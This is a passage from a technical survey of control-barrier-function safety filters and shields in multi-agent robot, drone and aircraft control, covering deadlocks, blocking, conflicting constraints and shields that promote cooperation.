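For a plain barrier filter and a nominal controller that would reach the goal if nothing were in the way, *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* gives an exact test. For a velocity-controlled robot, the test says that $x$ is an unwanted equilibrium if and only if

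$$h(x)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad u_{\text{nom}}(x) = -\lambda\,\nabla h(x)\ \text{ for some } \lambda>0.$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ points straight away from the obstacle, so the robot must be on the boundary with a nominal velocity that points straight into the obstacle. This is the same force balance with only one push, directed away from the obstacle.

The stability of such a point determines whether a nearby robot settles there. At a stable equilibrium, a robot that moves slightly away comes back. At a saddle point, it comes back after moving in some directions but drifts farther away after moving in others, so almost any disturbance frees it.

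Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) showed in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that unwanted equilibria can be stable even in very simple settings. They studied a controller that combines a barrier function with a control Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, where some available action always reduces it. A typical example is the squared distance to the goal. At every step, the controller looks for a small action that reduces $V$ quickly enough and meets the barrier condition. If it cannot do both, it keeps the barrier condition and allows $V$ to fall more slowly or even rise.

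For a velocity-controlled robot, they prove that the unwanted equilibria on the boundary occur where the gradients of $V$ and $h$ are parallel, so that $\nabla V = c\,\nabla h$ for some number $c$. Such a point is stable if the matrix

$$H_V - c\,H_h$$

is positive definite, where $H_V$ and $H_h$ contain the second derivatives of $V$ and $h$. In geometric terms, the contour line of $V$ through that point has to bend more sharply than the edge of the obstacle.

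Their example has the goal at the origin and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at $(0,3)$. The function $V = 3x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2$ penalises sideways distance from the goal six times as heavily as distance straight ahead. The unwanted equilibrium is at $(0,4.5)$, on the far side of the obstacle from the goal. The contour of $V$ there has a radius of curvature of 0.75, half the radius of the obstacle, so sliding along the edge in either direction raises $V$. In their simulation, even a robot that started at $(4,4)$, well to one side of the obstacle, got stuck at this point.

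The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this example, the matrix is positive along the edge of the obstacle ($6-3=3$) and negative at right angles to the edge ($1-3=-2$). The point is still stable because the barrier condition already controls motion towards and away from the edge.

A robot with a plain barrier filter gets stuck at the same point if its nominal policy moves downhill on $V$, with velocity $(-6x_1, -x_2)$. If the robot slips to one side of the obstacle, the nominal velocity pushes it strongly towards the centre line and back to that point. If the policy heads straight for the goal, with velocity $(-x_1,-x_2)$, the contours of $V$ are circles around the goal. The contour through $(0,4.5)$ has a radius of 4.5, so it is flatter than the obstacle, and the robot slides off after the slightest disturbance. In this layout, the point is stable when the sideways weight is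 more than three times the forward weight.

### Standstills that tuning can and cannot remove

The combined controller can also stop a robot in open space. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) locates all of the controller's equilibria, including those in the interior of the safe set. The interior equilibria arise because the progress requirement is relaxed. The controller trades off the size of the action against the lack of progress, and a parameter $p$ sets the weight on lack of progress.

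In one example, a robot without control drifts away from the goal at a speed equal to its distance from the goal. The controller stops it on a circle of radius $\sqrt{2/p}$ around the goal, where $p$ is a controller parameter, because the penalty for the effort of moving closer would exceed the penalty for the remaining lack of progress. The radius is 1.41 if $p$ is 1 and 0.14 if $p$ is 100, so a larger $p$ brings the robot closer to the goal but never all the way.

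A smaller $p$ can remove interior equilibria and still leave the machine stuck. In a second example, a machine with a position and a velocity has two unwanted interior equilibria whenever $p$ is above about 0.152. Below that value, those two points lie outside the safe set. In simulation with $p$ at 0.1, the machine moved to the boundary and stopped there.

Tan and Dimarogonas remove the interior equilibria other than the goal with a small change. They start from a nominal controller that already reduces $V$, and the program minimises the departure from this controller instead of the size of the whole action. They prove that the goal is then the only equilibrium in the interior, and that a machine starting close enough to the goal will reach it. In simulations of both examples, the machines reached the goal for every tested value of $p$, except when an obstacle was exactly in the way.

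That exception remains because no smooth controller can remove it. In their test, a round obstacle of radius 2 is centred at $(0,4)$, with the goal at the origin. A robot coming from directly behind the obstacle stops at $(0,6)$ whatever the value of $p$. Other robots go around the obstacle on whichever side they start. If neighbouring starting points must lead to neighbouring paths, some starting points in between must lead to neither side, and robots that start there cannot reach the goal.

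Reis and colleagues avoid this obstruction by giving the controller a memory. The controller rotates $V$ around the goal as the robot moves, so that the gradient of $V$ is never parallel to the gradient of $h$ near the obstacle. Two robots at the same position can then act differently if their stored rotations differ. In their simulations, every path reached the goal. However, Tan and Dimarogonas point out that the proof assumes the enlarged optimisation problem always has a solution.

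Smooth filters always have at least one unwanted equilibrium behind an isolated obstacle, so it matters how many of these equilibria are stable. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* proves a formula for plain barrier filters in two dimensions. If the unsafe region is a single bounded obstacle and every unwanted equilibrium is either stable or a saddle point, the number $k$ of unwanted equilibria is odd, with $(k+1)/2$ saddle points and $(k-1)/2$ stable ones. There is therefore always one more saddle point than there are stable unwanted equilibria, and if there is only one unwanted equilibrium, it is a saddle point.

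The downhill policy in the layout from Reis and colleagues fits this rule. It has three unwanted equilibria on the edge of the obstacle. One is stable and lies directly behind the obstacle, and the other two are saddle points about 66 degrees around the edge on either side. A robot that reaches the edge between the saddle points slides to the stable equilibrium and gets stuck, while one that reaches it further round escapes.

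If the robot must instead stay inside a bounded safe area, the number of unwanted equilibria is even, and half of them are stable. The number can be zero, for example when the area's boundary is a contour of a function that the nominal controller always reduces. The controller then never steers the robot out of the area, so the filter has nothing to correct.

### Why another barrier function gives the same standstill

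Many barrier functions can describe the same safe set. *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) proves that the number and location of unwanted equilibria are the same for all such functions that meet its conditions, so a designer cannot remove these equilibria by switching between those functions.

All the unwanted equilibria of a plain filter are on the boundary, where $h$ is zero. The term $\alpha h$ therefore disappears from the barrier condition for every value of $\alpha$, leaving only the requirement that the system not move against the gradient of $h$. Two barrier functions for the same set have gradients that point in the same direction at every boundary point, even if their lengths differ. Both functions allow the same actions there, so the filter selects the same one with either.

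In the head-on example, suppose the designer replaces distance squared minus 1 with distance minus 1. At 2 metres, each robot may now move at up to 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.375, and at 1.2 metres at up to 0.1 instead of 0.09. At 1 metre, the limit is zero with either formula. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 multiplies every limit by ten, but the limit at 1 metre remains zero, so the robots reach the same standstill sooner.

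Chen and colleagues also show that, for plain barrier filters, an equilibrium's stability is the same for all barrier functions in a broad class. The class includes any two functions that differ by a smooth positive factor, such as distance − 1 and distance² − 1 in the head-on example, where the factor is distance + 1. To move or destabilise an unwanted equilibrium, a designer has to change something else, such as the nominal policy, the shape of the safe set, or the weights the filter uses to measure closeness between actions.

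### Machines that circle or run away

A filtered robot can also fail without coming to rest. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* gives an example of a limit cycle in three dimensions. The obstacle is a ball of radius 1 whose centre is 2 units from the goal. Without a filter, the robot drifts to the goal while swirling around the line through the goal and the ball's centre. On the side of the ball away from the goal, the filter cancels the part of the motion that points into the ball but leaves the swirl, so the robot can circle forever on the ball's surface in a ring of radius 0.92. Since the ring lies on the boundary of the safe set, it exists for every choice of barrier function and $\alpha$.

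With these numbers, the ring is unstable. A robot slightly inside it spirals inwards and stops at the rearmost point of the ball, and a robot slightly outside it slides off and gets away. Noise would therefore end the circling, but might leave the robot deadlocked.

The same paper proves that, in two dimensions, a large enough $\alpha$ rules out limit cycles if the unsafe region consists of finitely many separate pieces. Every path that does not go to infinity then ends at an equilibrium, either the goal or an unwanted one. This is an exception to the rule that retuning the filter makes no difference, because $\alpha$ can affect whether the robot circles in the interior of the safe set, even though it cannot move an equilibrium.

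A machine's state can grow without limit when the machine has fewer controls than quantities to control. Suppose $x_1$ grows at the rate $x_1 + x_2$, the controller can change only $x_2$, and the safety rule requires $x_2$ to stay at or above $-1$. To bring $x_1$ down from 2, the controller would have to push $x_2$ below $-2$. The filter forbids this, so $x_1$ grows without limit, passing 20 within three time units, while the machine satisfies the safety rule throughout. Without the filter, a suitable nominal controller could have brought both quantities to zero.

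*When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) studies this failure in general. A barrier condition keeps one function of the state non-negative, but the rest of the state may still diverge. The paper gives conditions under which the whole state stays bounded. The main condition is that a controller must be able to stabilise the rest of the state with an input that is never negative, because the barrier condition restricts the machine in one direction only. In the example above, such an input can only push $x_1$ up, so the condition fails.

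Velocity-controlled robots do not face this danger because they have one control for each position coordinate. For machines with fewer controls, *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* proves that paths stay bounded if the boundary of the safe set is bounded and $\alpha$ is large enough for the region where the machine starts.

### When noise frees the robots

Noise in a real robot's sensors and motors readily ends a deadlock at a saddle point, though it does not end every deadlock. Two robots that meet head-on are at a saddle point, because any small rotation of the line between them grows. In experiments with two wheeled robots, Grover and colleagues found that deadlock occurred only if the robots faced each other exactly at the start. Sensor noise made this alignment so hard to arrange that the researchers had to begin the test with the robots already in deadlock positions. Robots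 that meet almost head-on avoid deadlock but still lose time, because the filters slow them long before they slide past each other.

With three robots, the same noise did not help, and the robots stalled without any special arrangement. The number of pushes on each robot probably explains the difference. A single push can cancel velocity in only one direction, so any sideways component gets through. In the triangle, each robot has two neighbours whose directions are 60 degrees apart, and two pushes together can cancel any velocity that points between them. The filter still outputs zero when the nominal velocity is up to 30 degrees off the centre of the triangle, so a small error in the velocity changes only the sizes of the two pushes.

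The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Grover and colleagues saw only triangles, never chains, in their simulations and on the real robots. Each robot at the end of a chain gets only one push, so a small error is enough to let it slide away.

Noise also helps little at a stable equilibrium behind an obstacle. With the downhill policy in the layout from Reis and colleagues, a disturbance would have to carry the robot more than 1.7 metres along the edge of an obstacle only 3 metres across before the robot stopped sliding back. In one example from *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, a whole segment of the boundary consists of unwanted equilibria, so a small nudge along the segment only moves the robot from one equilibrium to another. A better nominal controller may not solve the problem either. The same paper includes an obstacle with an inward-curving edge that has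 a stable unwanted equilibrium for every nominal controller that would otherwise reach the goal.

Some designers deliberately add random nudges to break deadlocks. Grover and colleagues object that a nudge can itself violate the safety condition, and that even if it works, the filter that caused the deadlock takes over again and may cause another. They instead use a fixed manoeuvre in which the stalled robots rotate around one another at the minimum distance until their paths are clear.

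## How shields make agents obstruct one another

In the head-on standstill, each robot's filter handled half of the collision avoidance. Designers can divide this work differently, which affects which robot gives way, how much space the robots keep between them, and whether one robot pushes another backwards.

### Three ways to divide the duty

For two velocity-controlled robots, the barrier condition contains both velocities:

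$$2(p_1-p_2)\cdot(u_1-u_2) + \alpha h \ge 0.$$

Neither robot can check this condition alone, because how fast one can safely approach depends on what the other does. A joint filter solves one optimisation for both robots, finding the pair of velocities that meets the condition and is closest to the proposed pair.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) apply a joint filter to a whole team. The filter needs every agent's state and proposed action, and it has a constraint for every pair of agents. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and solving the filter's joint problem for them took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available at each control step. The researchers therefore use the filter only during training and run the finished policy without it.

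In the equal split from the head-on example, each robot gets half of the allowance $\alpha h$ and limits its own approach speed to match. The pair is safe if both comply, and neither needs to know what the other proposes. *Integrating Opinion Dynamics into Safety Control for Decentralized Airplane Encounter Resolution* (2025) uses the same split for aircraft.

Like the strict shields at the crossing, a worst-case filter guards against anything a neighbour might do. It works without cooperation but needs a lot of space. *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2026) uses such a filter for two aerial robots and one ground robot searching for targets in an arena 10 metres square. Each filter scales down the proposed action until the robot's predicted path avoids everywhere a neighbour could reach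 in the next tenth of a second.

The robots have a radius of half a metre and a top speed of 10 metres per second, so the filter closes off a square 4.1 metres wide around an aerial neighbour and a circle of the same width around the ground robot. For the second aerial robot, these two areas together can cover 30 of the arena's 100 square metres. The filter can shrink an action but not redirect it, so it cannot steer a robot around a neighbour. Calzolari and colleagues varied the rewards but not the filter, so their experiments do not measure how much this caution reduces the team's performance.

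### The same meeting under each filter

Suppose robots A and B face each other at the minimum distance of 1 metre. A's policy outputs a velocity of 1 metre per second towards B, and B's policy outputs 0.5 metres per second towards A. Since $h$ is zero at this distance, the joint condition requires only that the gap not shrink.

The joint filter meets this requirement with the least total change by altering each velocity by 0.75 metres per second. Both robots then move in A's direction at 0.25 metres per second, so A advances while B backs away from its own goal.

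Both robots stop under the equal split, as in the head-on standstill. Under a worst-case filter, each robot must retreat as fast as the other could approach. If the top speed is 1 metre per second and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the robots back away until they are about 2.41 metres apart, then stop.

| Filter | A's speed towards its goal (m/s) | B's speed towards its goal (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
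| Joint | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Equal split | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | −1, slowing to 0 | −1, slowing to 0 |

As before, the correction does not depend on the team's objective. The joint filter pushes B back only because A's policy proposed the higher speed. B would stay where it is if its policy also proposed 1 metre per second. A policy trained behind a joint filter to maximise its own reward might therefore learn to exaggerate its proposals.

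Pushing can also end in deadlock. Suppose A's goal is 10 metres away, B's is 5 metres away, and each policy proposes a speed of one tenth of the remaining distance per second. As A pushes B back, A's proposed speed falls and B's rises. After 2.5 metres both policies propose 0.75 metres per second and the robots stop, each 7.5 metres from its goal. Both could get through if one stepped aside, but a least-change filter keeps them face to face, as in the head-on meeting.

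### Unequal shares

A designer can give one robot more of the allowance $\alpha h$ than the other. The allowance is zero at the minimum distance, so unequal shares matter only while the robots are farther apart than that.

Suppose B drives ahead of A in the same direction at 0.5 metres per second, with the same minimum distance and $\alpha$ as before. With an equal split, A can match B's speed only if it stays 2.41 metres behind. B does not need its half of the allowance because it is moving away from A. If A had the whole allowance, it could follow at 1.62 metres.

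Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, make this argument against the equal split. Earlier filters, they note, sometimes divided the allowance in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits. Their own rule gives vehicle $i$ the share

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij}+\ell}{f_{ij}+f_{ji}+2\ell},$$

where $f_{ij}$ is how far vehicle $j$ lies ahead of vehicle $i$, or zero if it lies behind, and $\ell$ is a fixed offset. If one car is 10 metres behind another and $\ell$ is 1 metre, the rear car gets eleven twelfths of the allowance. Two cars that face each other still get half each, so this rule does not settle which of them should yield.

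In simulated roundabout traffic based on recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles, vehicles controlled by Xu and colleagues' filtered policies had a median travel time 14 per cent shorter than the human drivers' and did not collide. That result reflects the learned policy and the whole filter, not just the sharing rule.

*Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) uses an auction among the agents to assign the duty by cost. This reduces redundant constraints and makes it easier to find a permitted action in dense traffic. Designers can also build into the filter a preference about which agent yields.

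### Aircraft that block each other

Agents can obstruct one another without stopping. *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies two aircraft that fly at a constant speed and can change only their heading. In earlier tests of collision-avoidance systems at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, pairs of aircraft had flown side by side for long periods, each trying and failing to get past the other. Qi and colleagues reproduced this behaviour with equal-split barrier filters.

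When the aircraft are a distance $d$ apart, each must steer at least an angle $\Delta$ away from the other, where

$$\cos\Delta = \frac{\alpha h}{4vd}.$$

If the right-hand side exceeds 1, every heading is safe. In one simulation, the speed is 5, the minimum distance is 30 and $\alpha$ is 3. The aircraft can fly in any direction while they are more than about 33.5 apart. At a distance of 31, each must steer at least 73 degrees away from the other, and at 30 the minimum is 90 degrees.

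Suppose the southern aircraft flies north-east and the northern one flies south-east, so that their paths cross. As they close in, each filter turns its aircraft to the nearest safe heading. Both headings approach due east, so the aircraft end up flying in parallel, each blocking the other. They stay parallel until one aircraft's target lies directly beyond the other aircraft. Qi and colleagues write that "individual optimality can lead to a greater overall loss".

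Qi and colleagues call this blocking. It ends by itself, unlike deadlock or livelock, and it arises much more readily than deadlock. They calculate that if the other aircraft is at a random point on a circle around the first and has a random heading, the chance of blocking is one in eight and the chance of deadlock is zero. They also saw blocking with two other common avoidance methods, so the barrier function is not the cause.

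Shielded agents can obstruct one another when nothing decides who goes first. In 100 simulated encounters that Qi and colleagues set up to be prone to blocking, a fixed priority cut the average flight time by 16.7 per cent. Choosing the aircraft whose detour would save the most time cut it by 21.3 per cent.

### Constraints that conflict when a third agent arrives

With three agents, the action that prevents one collision can cause another, which can't happen with two agents because there is only one collision to avoid. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for drones and air taxis and proposes a training method for avoiding it.

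They begin with a safe set for each pair. For every relative state $s$ of two agents, they compute

$$V(s) = \max_{\text{both agents' actions}}\ \min_{\text{time}}\ \text{distance},$$

the closest approach if both agents do their best to stay apart. The pair is safe if $V$ is at least the minimum distance, and $V$ minus the minimum distance serves as the barrier function. Both agents solve the same joint optimisation for the pair, and each carries out its own part of the solution.

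The definition of $V$ allows both agents to take their best action, and an agent's best action may differ from one pair to another. Suppose three vehicles in a single lane must keep 5 metres apart and can each change speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. C has broken down. B is 8 metres behind C and moving towards it at 2 metres per second. A is 6.5 metres behind B and moving at 4 metres per second.

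Each pair is safe on its own. B needs 2 metres to stop behind C and has 3 to spare. A needs 8 metres to stop behind C and has 9.5. A and B can avoid each other if A brakes while B speeds up, since the gap then shrinks by only 1 metre and they have 1.5 to spare.

The three vehicles together cannot avoid a violation. B has to stop within 3 metres because of C, which leaves A only 4.5 of the 8 metres it needs to stop. The calculation for A and B relies on B speeding up, but the one for B and C relies on B braking.

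Researchers who compute safe sets call a region a leaky corner if its states are safe for every pair of agents but unsafe for the group. In Choi and colleagues' example, three air taxis start inside all three pairwise safe sets and all try to avoid a collision, but they still come closer than the minimum distance. Conflicting constraints can also leave agents with only safe actions that make no progress. The result is gridlock, in which agents keep one another from carrying out their tasks.

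Computing the safe set for three agents directly would remove leaky corners for that group, but it is usually impractical. The relative state has five numbers for two air taxis and nine for three. With 50 grid points per number, a table of $V$ would grow from about 300 million entries to about 2,000 trillion.

Xu and colleagues avoid conflicts in another way, with a filter that permits an action only if all the vehicles could then brake to a stop together without colliding. Since this joint braking satisfies every constraint at once, they can prove that the constraints never conflict. In the lane example, the filter would have slowed A much earlier. The proof assumes an exact model, reliable communication without delay, and vehicles that can stop. It therefore doesn't cover Choi and colleagues' air taxis, which rely on their wings for lift and have to keep moving at 60 knots or more.

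### A conflict range and a filter for one neighbour

Choi and colleagues look for a simple condition under which an agent's constraints cannot conflict. They compute a second function, $V_{\text{worst}}$, which is the closest two agents will come if one tries to stay away and the other tries to get as close as possible. The conflict range is the smallest separation at and beyond which $V_{\text{worst}}$ never falls below the minimum distance, whatever the agents' speeds and headings. It is 1 metre for their small drones, which must stay half a metre apart, and 4,600 feet for air taxis, which must stay 2,200 feet apart.

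Choi and colleagues prove that an agent is free of conflicts if every pair it belongs to is safe and at most one neighbour is within its conflict range. The agent can coordinate with that neighbour, and all the others can keep clear of the agent whatever it does. The proof covers only collisions with that agent. Its neighbours may still obstruct one another, which Choi and colleagues describe as an open problem.

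In operation, each agent's filter evaluates the barrier function for every neighbour in view and enforces only the constraint for the neighbour with the lowest value, which is the most urgent threat. The optimisation therefore never contains two contradictory constraints.

The agents may still conflict. If A's most urgent neighbour is B and B's is C, A's filter solves a joint problem in which B helps to avoid A, while B acts on the solution to a different joint problem with C. The team's safety then depends on how rarely such situations arise, which Choi and colleagues leave to the learned policy.

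### A penalty for crowding and a filter that starts halfway

The policy learns from a reward for reaching a series of waypoints, minus a penalty for crowding. The penalty applies only if at least two neighbours are within the conflict range $r$. Each neighbour inside the range then adds

$$(r - d)\times \max(0,\ -\,p\cdot v),$$

where $d$ is its distance, $p$ its relative position and $v$ its relative velocity. The second factor is zero unless the neighbour is getting closer. For drones with a conflict range of 1 metre, a neighbour at 0.8 metres that approaches at 0.5 metres per second adds $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. Two such neighbours lead to a penalty of 0.16, and one alone leads to none, because one filter can deal with one neighbour.

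The agents spend the first half of training without a filter or a penalty, so that they can learn the task without restrictions. Halfway through, the researchers switch on both. The minimum distance starts at zero and grows to its final value, and the conflict range grows with it. This schedule is meant to prevent a strict filter early in training from discouraging exploration and making the policy too conservative.

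### Results with drones

Choi and colleagues compared nine ways of training in simulation, testing each one 100 times per scenario. The safety filter was on in every test, so the differences come from what the policies had learned. The table covers one scenario with six drones and one with three. In both, each drone had to reach three waypoints, and all the drones shared the first two. "Crowding" is the percentage of recorded events in which several neighbours were inside a drone's conflict range.

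| Training method | Waypoints reached, six drones | Crowding, six drones | Waypoints reached, three drones | Crowding, three drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 2.11 | 21.9% | 2.14 | 16.2% |
| Filter without the gradual introduction | 2.20 | 17.1% | 2.17 | 13.4% |
| Filter from halfway | 2.33 | 16.9% | 2.78 | 11.8% |
| Filter from halfway, crowding penalty | 2.42 | 15.1% | 2.71 | 10.8% |
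| Filter from halfway, penalty for each correction | 1.74 | 6.9% | 2.20 | 8.6% |

Most of the improvement came from training with the filter and introducing it gradually. The crowding penalty helped a little with six drones, but with three it slightly reduced the number of waypoints reached. Penalising the policy for every correction by the filter kept the drones well apart, but they reached fewer waypoints than with the crowding penalty, so a team can evidently reduce its conflicts by doing less of its task.

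The researchers then flew three real drones through two shared waypoints to separate landing places. The team finished in 12.95 seconds with the full method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without a filter but flown with one. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from the others as they passed the first waypoint, so that drone missed it and had to come round again. This flight directly shows a shield causing agents with a workable policy to obstruct each other, but the researchers give only one time for each policy, and a motion-capture system supplied positions that the drones would otherwise have had to sense.

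A further simulation compared Choi and colleagues' method with a hand-designed barrier filter and with the method from Zhang and colleagues' discrete-time paper, which learns its barrier function without a model of the drones' motion. With four drones, all three methods did well. With eight drones that had to swap between two lines, Choi and colleagues' method brought every drone to its goal and always kept the minimum distance between them. The hand-designed filter brought 93 per cent of the drones to their goals and the learned one brought all of them, but with both, the drones were too close in about 9 per cent of the recorded data. Each comparison used 25 runs, and the learned method had less information to work with.

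### Results with air taxis

The air-taxi simulations used estimates of future peak traffic around San Francisco Bay and a minimum distance of 1,500 feet between aircraft. In one scenario, eight aircraft merged into a single corridor, and in the other, sixteen flew along two crossing corridors. The near-collision figures are the share of recorded data in which two aircraft were closer than the minimum, and each result is an average over 25 runs.

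| Training method | Travel time, merging (s) | Near-collisions, merging | Travel time, crossing (s) | Near-collisions, crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 675.6 | 0.055% | 987.4 | 0.058% |
| Filter from halfway | 617.9 | 0.042% | 780.5 | 0.129% |
| Filter from halfway, crowding penalty | 450.5 | 0.021% | 660.8 | 0.056% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios. The crowding penalty mattered much more here than for the drones. With the filter alone, aircraft got through the crossing faster but came too close more than twice as often as without it. A likely reason is that air taxis cannot wait. An aircraft that misses a waypoint has to fly a full circle, which takes at least 63 seconds at the maximum turning rate, so avoiding a conflict early saves a lot of time.

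The measure of crowding does not fit this explanation neatly. In the merging scenario, the policy trained without a filter had the longest travel time but the least crowding, at 2.4 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for the full method.

Near-collisions occurred with every method, which is consistent with a guarantee that covers only pairs of agents. Choi and colleagues also note that they analysed only two dimensions, tested no fixed-wing aircraft, and did not examine the effect of a limited communication range.

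### Shields that steer agents towards cooperation

A shield can also improve cooperation if its rules are about cooperating. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in several simple games. A probabilistic logic shield works on the policy's probabilities before the agent draws an action. If the policy $\pi$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, the shielded policy chooses it with probability

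$$\pi^+(a\mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_b P(\text{safe}\mid s,b)\,\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

Here $P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action complies with the designer's rules. Suppose this probability is 0.9 for cooperation and 0.1 for defection, and that a policy cooperates with probability 0.2 and defects with probability 0.8 before shielding. The shielded policy then cooperates with probability $0.18/0.26$, or about 69 per cent.

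In this work, "safe" can mean complying with any social norm. The shield makes compliance at least as likely as it would be without the shield, but an agent can still break a norm at a given step unless the shield rates the forbidden action as completely unsafe.

In one of the games, a stag hunt, two players earn 5 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares, while a player who hunts the stag alone receives a penalty. Agents without a shield learned to hunt hares and earned 1.99 on average. A shield that forbade hunting hares raised this average to 5.

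Another shield encoded a mixed strategy in which players hunt the stag 60 per cent of the time. It compared each agent's last 50 actions with that ratio and made an action less likely the further the agent had strayed from it. The agents hunted the stag about 58 per cent of the time and earned 2.63.

In the centipede game, two players share a pot that grows as long as both continue, and either can stop early to take the slightly larger share. Under standard game theory, the first player should stop at once. Agents with a shield that forbade stopping averaged a return of 100.5, while agents without one averaged between 30 and 43, depending on the learning method.

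These gains are unsurprising, because the shield forces agents to take the better action. Still, they show that restricting individual actions can move a team from a poor stable outcome to a good one.

A harder test used a five-by-five grid with two agents, one stag and two plants. An agent can harvest a plant alone for a reward of 2. Each agent receives 10 if both reach the stag in the same step, but an agent that attacks it alone loses 2.

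Chatterji and Acar wrote two shields for this game. The weak shield has one rule, which applies only when both agents are next to the stag: they should attack. The strong shield adds that each agent should walk towards the stag and wait beside it until the other arrives.

| Shield | Stags per episode | Plants per episode | Failed solo hunts per episode | Reward in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
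| None | 0.09 | 18.7 | 5.5 | 16 |
| Weak | 12.8 | 18.7 | 14.3 | 80 |
| Strong | 77.3 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 393 |

The stronger restriction led to much better teamwork. It instructs the agent to wait, much as a robot's shield does when it outputs "stay", but the agent waits at a useful place for a specific event.

### How a shield on some agents affects the others

Chatterji and Acar also shielded only some members of a group of five. On the grid, the number of stags hunted rose with each additional shielded agent. That number includes the shielded agents' own hunts, so the rise alone does not prove that the unshielded agents changed their behaviour. Comparing groups that shared more or less of their learning gives better evidence. When all five agents used the same neural network for their policies, two shielded agents were enough for the group to hunt far more stags than groups with separate policies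 did.

The shared network explains much of this influence. Training adjusts the network to comply with the shield, and the unshielded agents use the same network to act. Robots that learn separately would not influence one another in this way, but they might still respond to incentives. In the two-player stag hunt, an agent earns a higher reward on average from hunting the stag than from hunting a hare if its partner hunts the stag more than 60 per cent of the time, so a reliable partner makes cooperation worthwhile.

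Steering a group in this way can also harm it. In a public goods game, each player decides whether to put coins into a common pot, which the game multiplies by a varying factor and divides equally. With five players and an average factor between 1 and 5, contributing benefits the group but costs the contributor coins. In most of that range, cooperation and rewards rose with the number of shielded agents that always contributed. With an average factor of 0.5, contributions lose value on average, so these agents lowered the group's rewards. Agents with a shared policy followed their example most closely.

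### What decides whether a shield helps or harms cooperation

How much agents obstruct one another depends largely on whether the shield's rules describe a joint plan or only a minimum distance. Robots can keep their distance by taking turns, by pushing one another back or by all standing still, and a barrier filter selects whichever is closest to the actions they proposed. The strong shield on the grid rules out most of the useless options because it specifies where to wait and for whom.

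Writing such a rule requires the designer to know a good plan in advance, as the public goods game shows. Chatterji and Acar also note that their shields depend on expert knowledge and take much more computation as the number of states and actions grows. None of their games involved collisions, so it is unclear how well a cooperative norm would work alongside a strict safety constraint.

If the shield enforces only a distance between agents, the policy has to provide the cooperation. In Choi and colleagues' two real drone flights, both flown with a filter, the team took about twice as long with the policy trained without one. Their simulations also suggest that training with the filter helps drones, which can slow down and wait. For aircraft that cannot stop, training with the filter was not enough at the crossing. The policy also had to learn to avoid crowded places where the filter could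 no longer satisfy every aircraft's constraints.

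## Stalling under automaton shields and backup policies

Automaton shields and backup policies replace an agent's whole action, often with "stay" or "brake", whereas a barrier filter can reduce its velocity gradually. These shields and policies usually don't factor in the agents' goals, so they don't favour actions that would end the wait.

### How a designer builds an automaton shield

In the example from ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, a blue agent and an orange agent share a row of six cells. Each can move left, move right or stay, and earns a reward for reaching either end. The designer's coarse model contains only the distance between the agents and how each joint action changes it. For safety, the agents must never enter the same cell or swap cells. When blue is directly to the left of orange, this requirement rules out three of the nine joint actions, written with blue's action first: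 (stay, left), (right, stay) and (right, left).

In the resulting game against the environment, the agents count as one player and win by staying safe for ever. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, set out the usual way to solve such a game:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. In every state, strike out each action that could lead to a marked state.
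3. Mark every state that has no actions left, and repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

Suppose a car is driving towards a cliff. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. If it is one cell from the edge at speed 2, it can slow only to 1, which takes it to the edge, so the first pass marks this state. If it is three cells from the edge at speed 3, it can slow only to 2, which leaves it one cell from the edge at speed 2, so the second pass marks this state too.

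The remaining actions make up the shield. A safety requirement always has a single most permissive shield, which allows every action that any safe shield would allow (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024, *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*).

### Why standing still always passes

If both agents in the row stay put, the distance between them does not change. The shield therefore allows (stay, stay) in every safe state, and two agents that stand still forever win the safety game. If orange keeps proposing "left" while blue stays next to it, the shield holds orange in place indefinitely.

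The outcome can differ when the agents propose to move head-on, as in (right, left). Substituting (stay, stay) changes both actions, while substituting (left, left) or (right, right) changes only one. A shield that changes as few actions as possible would therefore make one agent back away, much as the joint barrier filter does.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested two shielded agents on four grid maps, with the shield on throughout training. The table gives the average number of steps until both agents reached their targets.

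| Map | Shortest possible | No shield | One central shield | Regional shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
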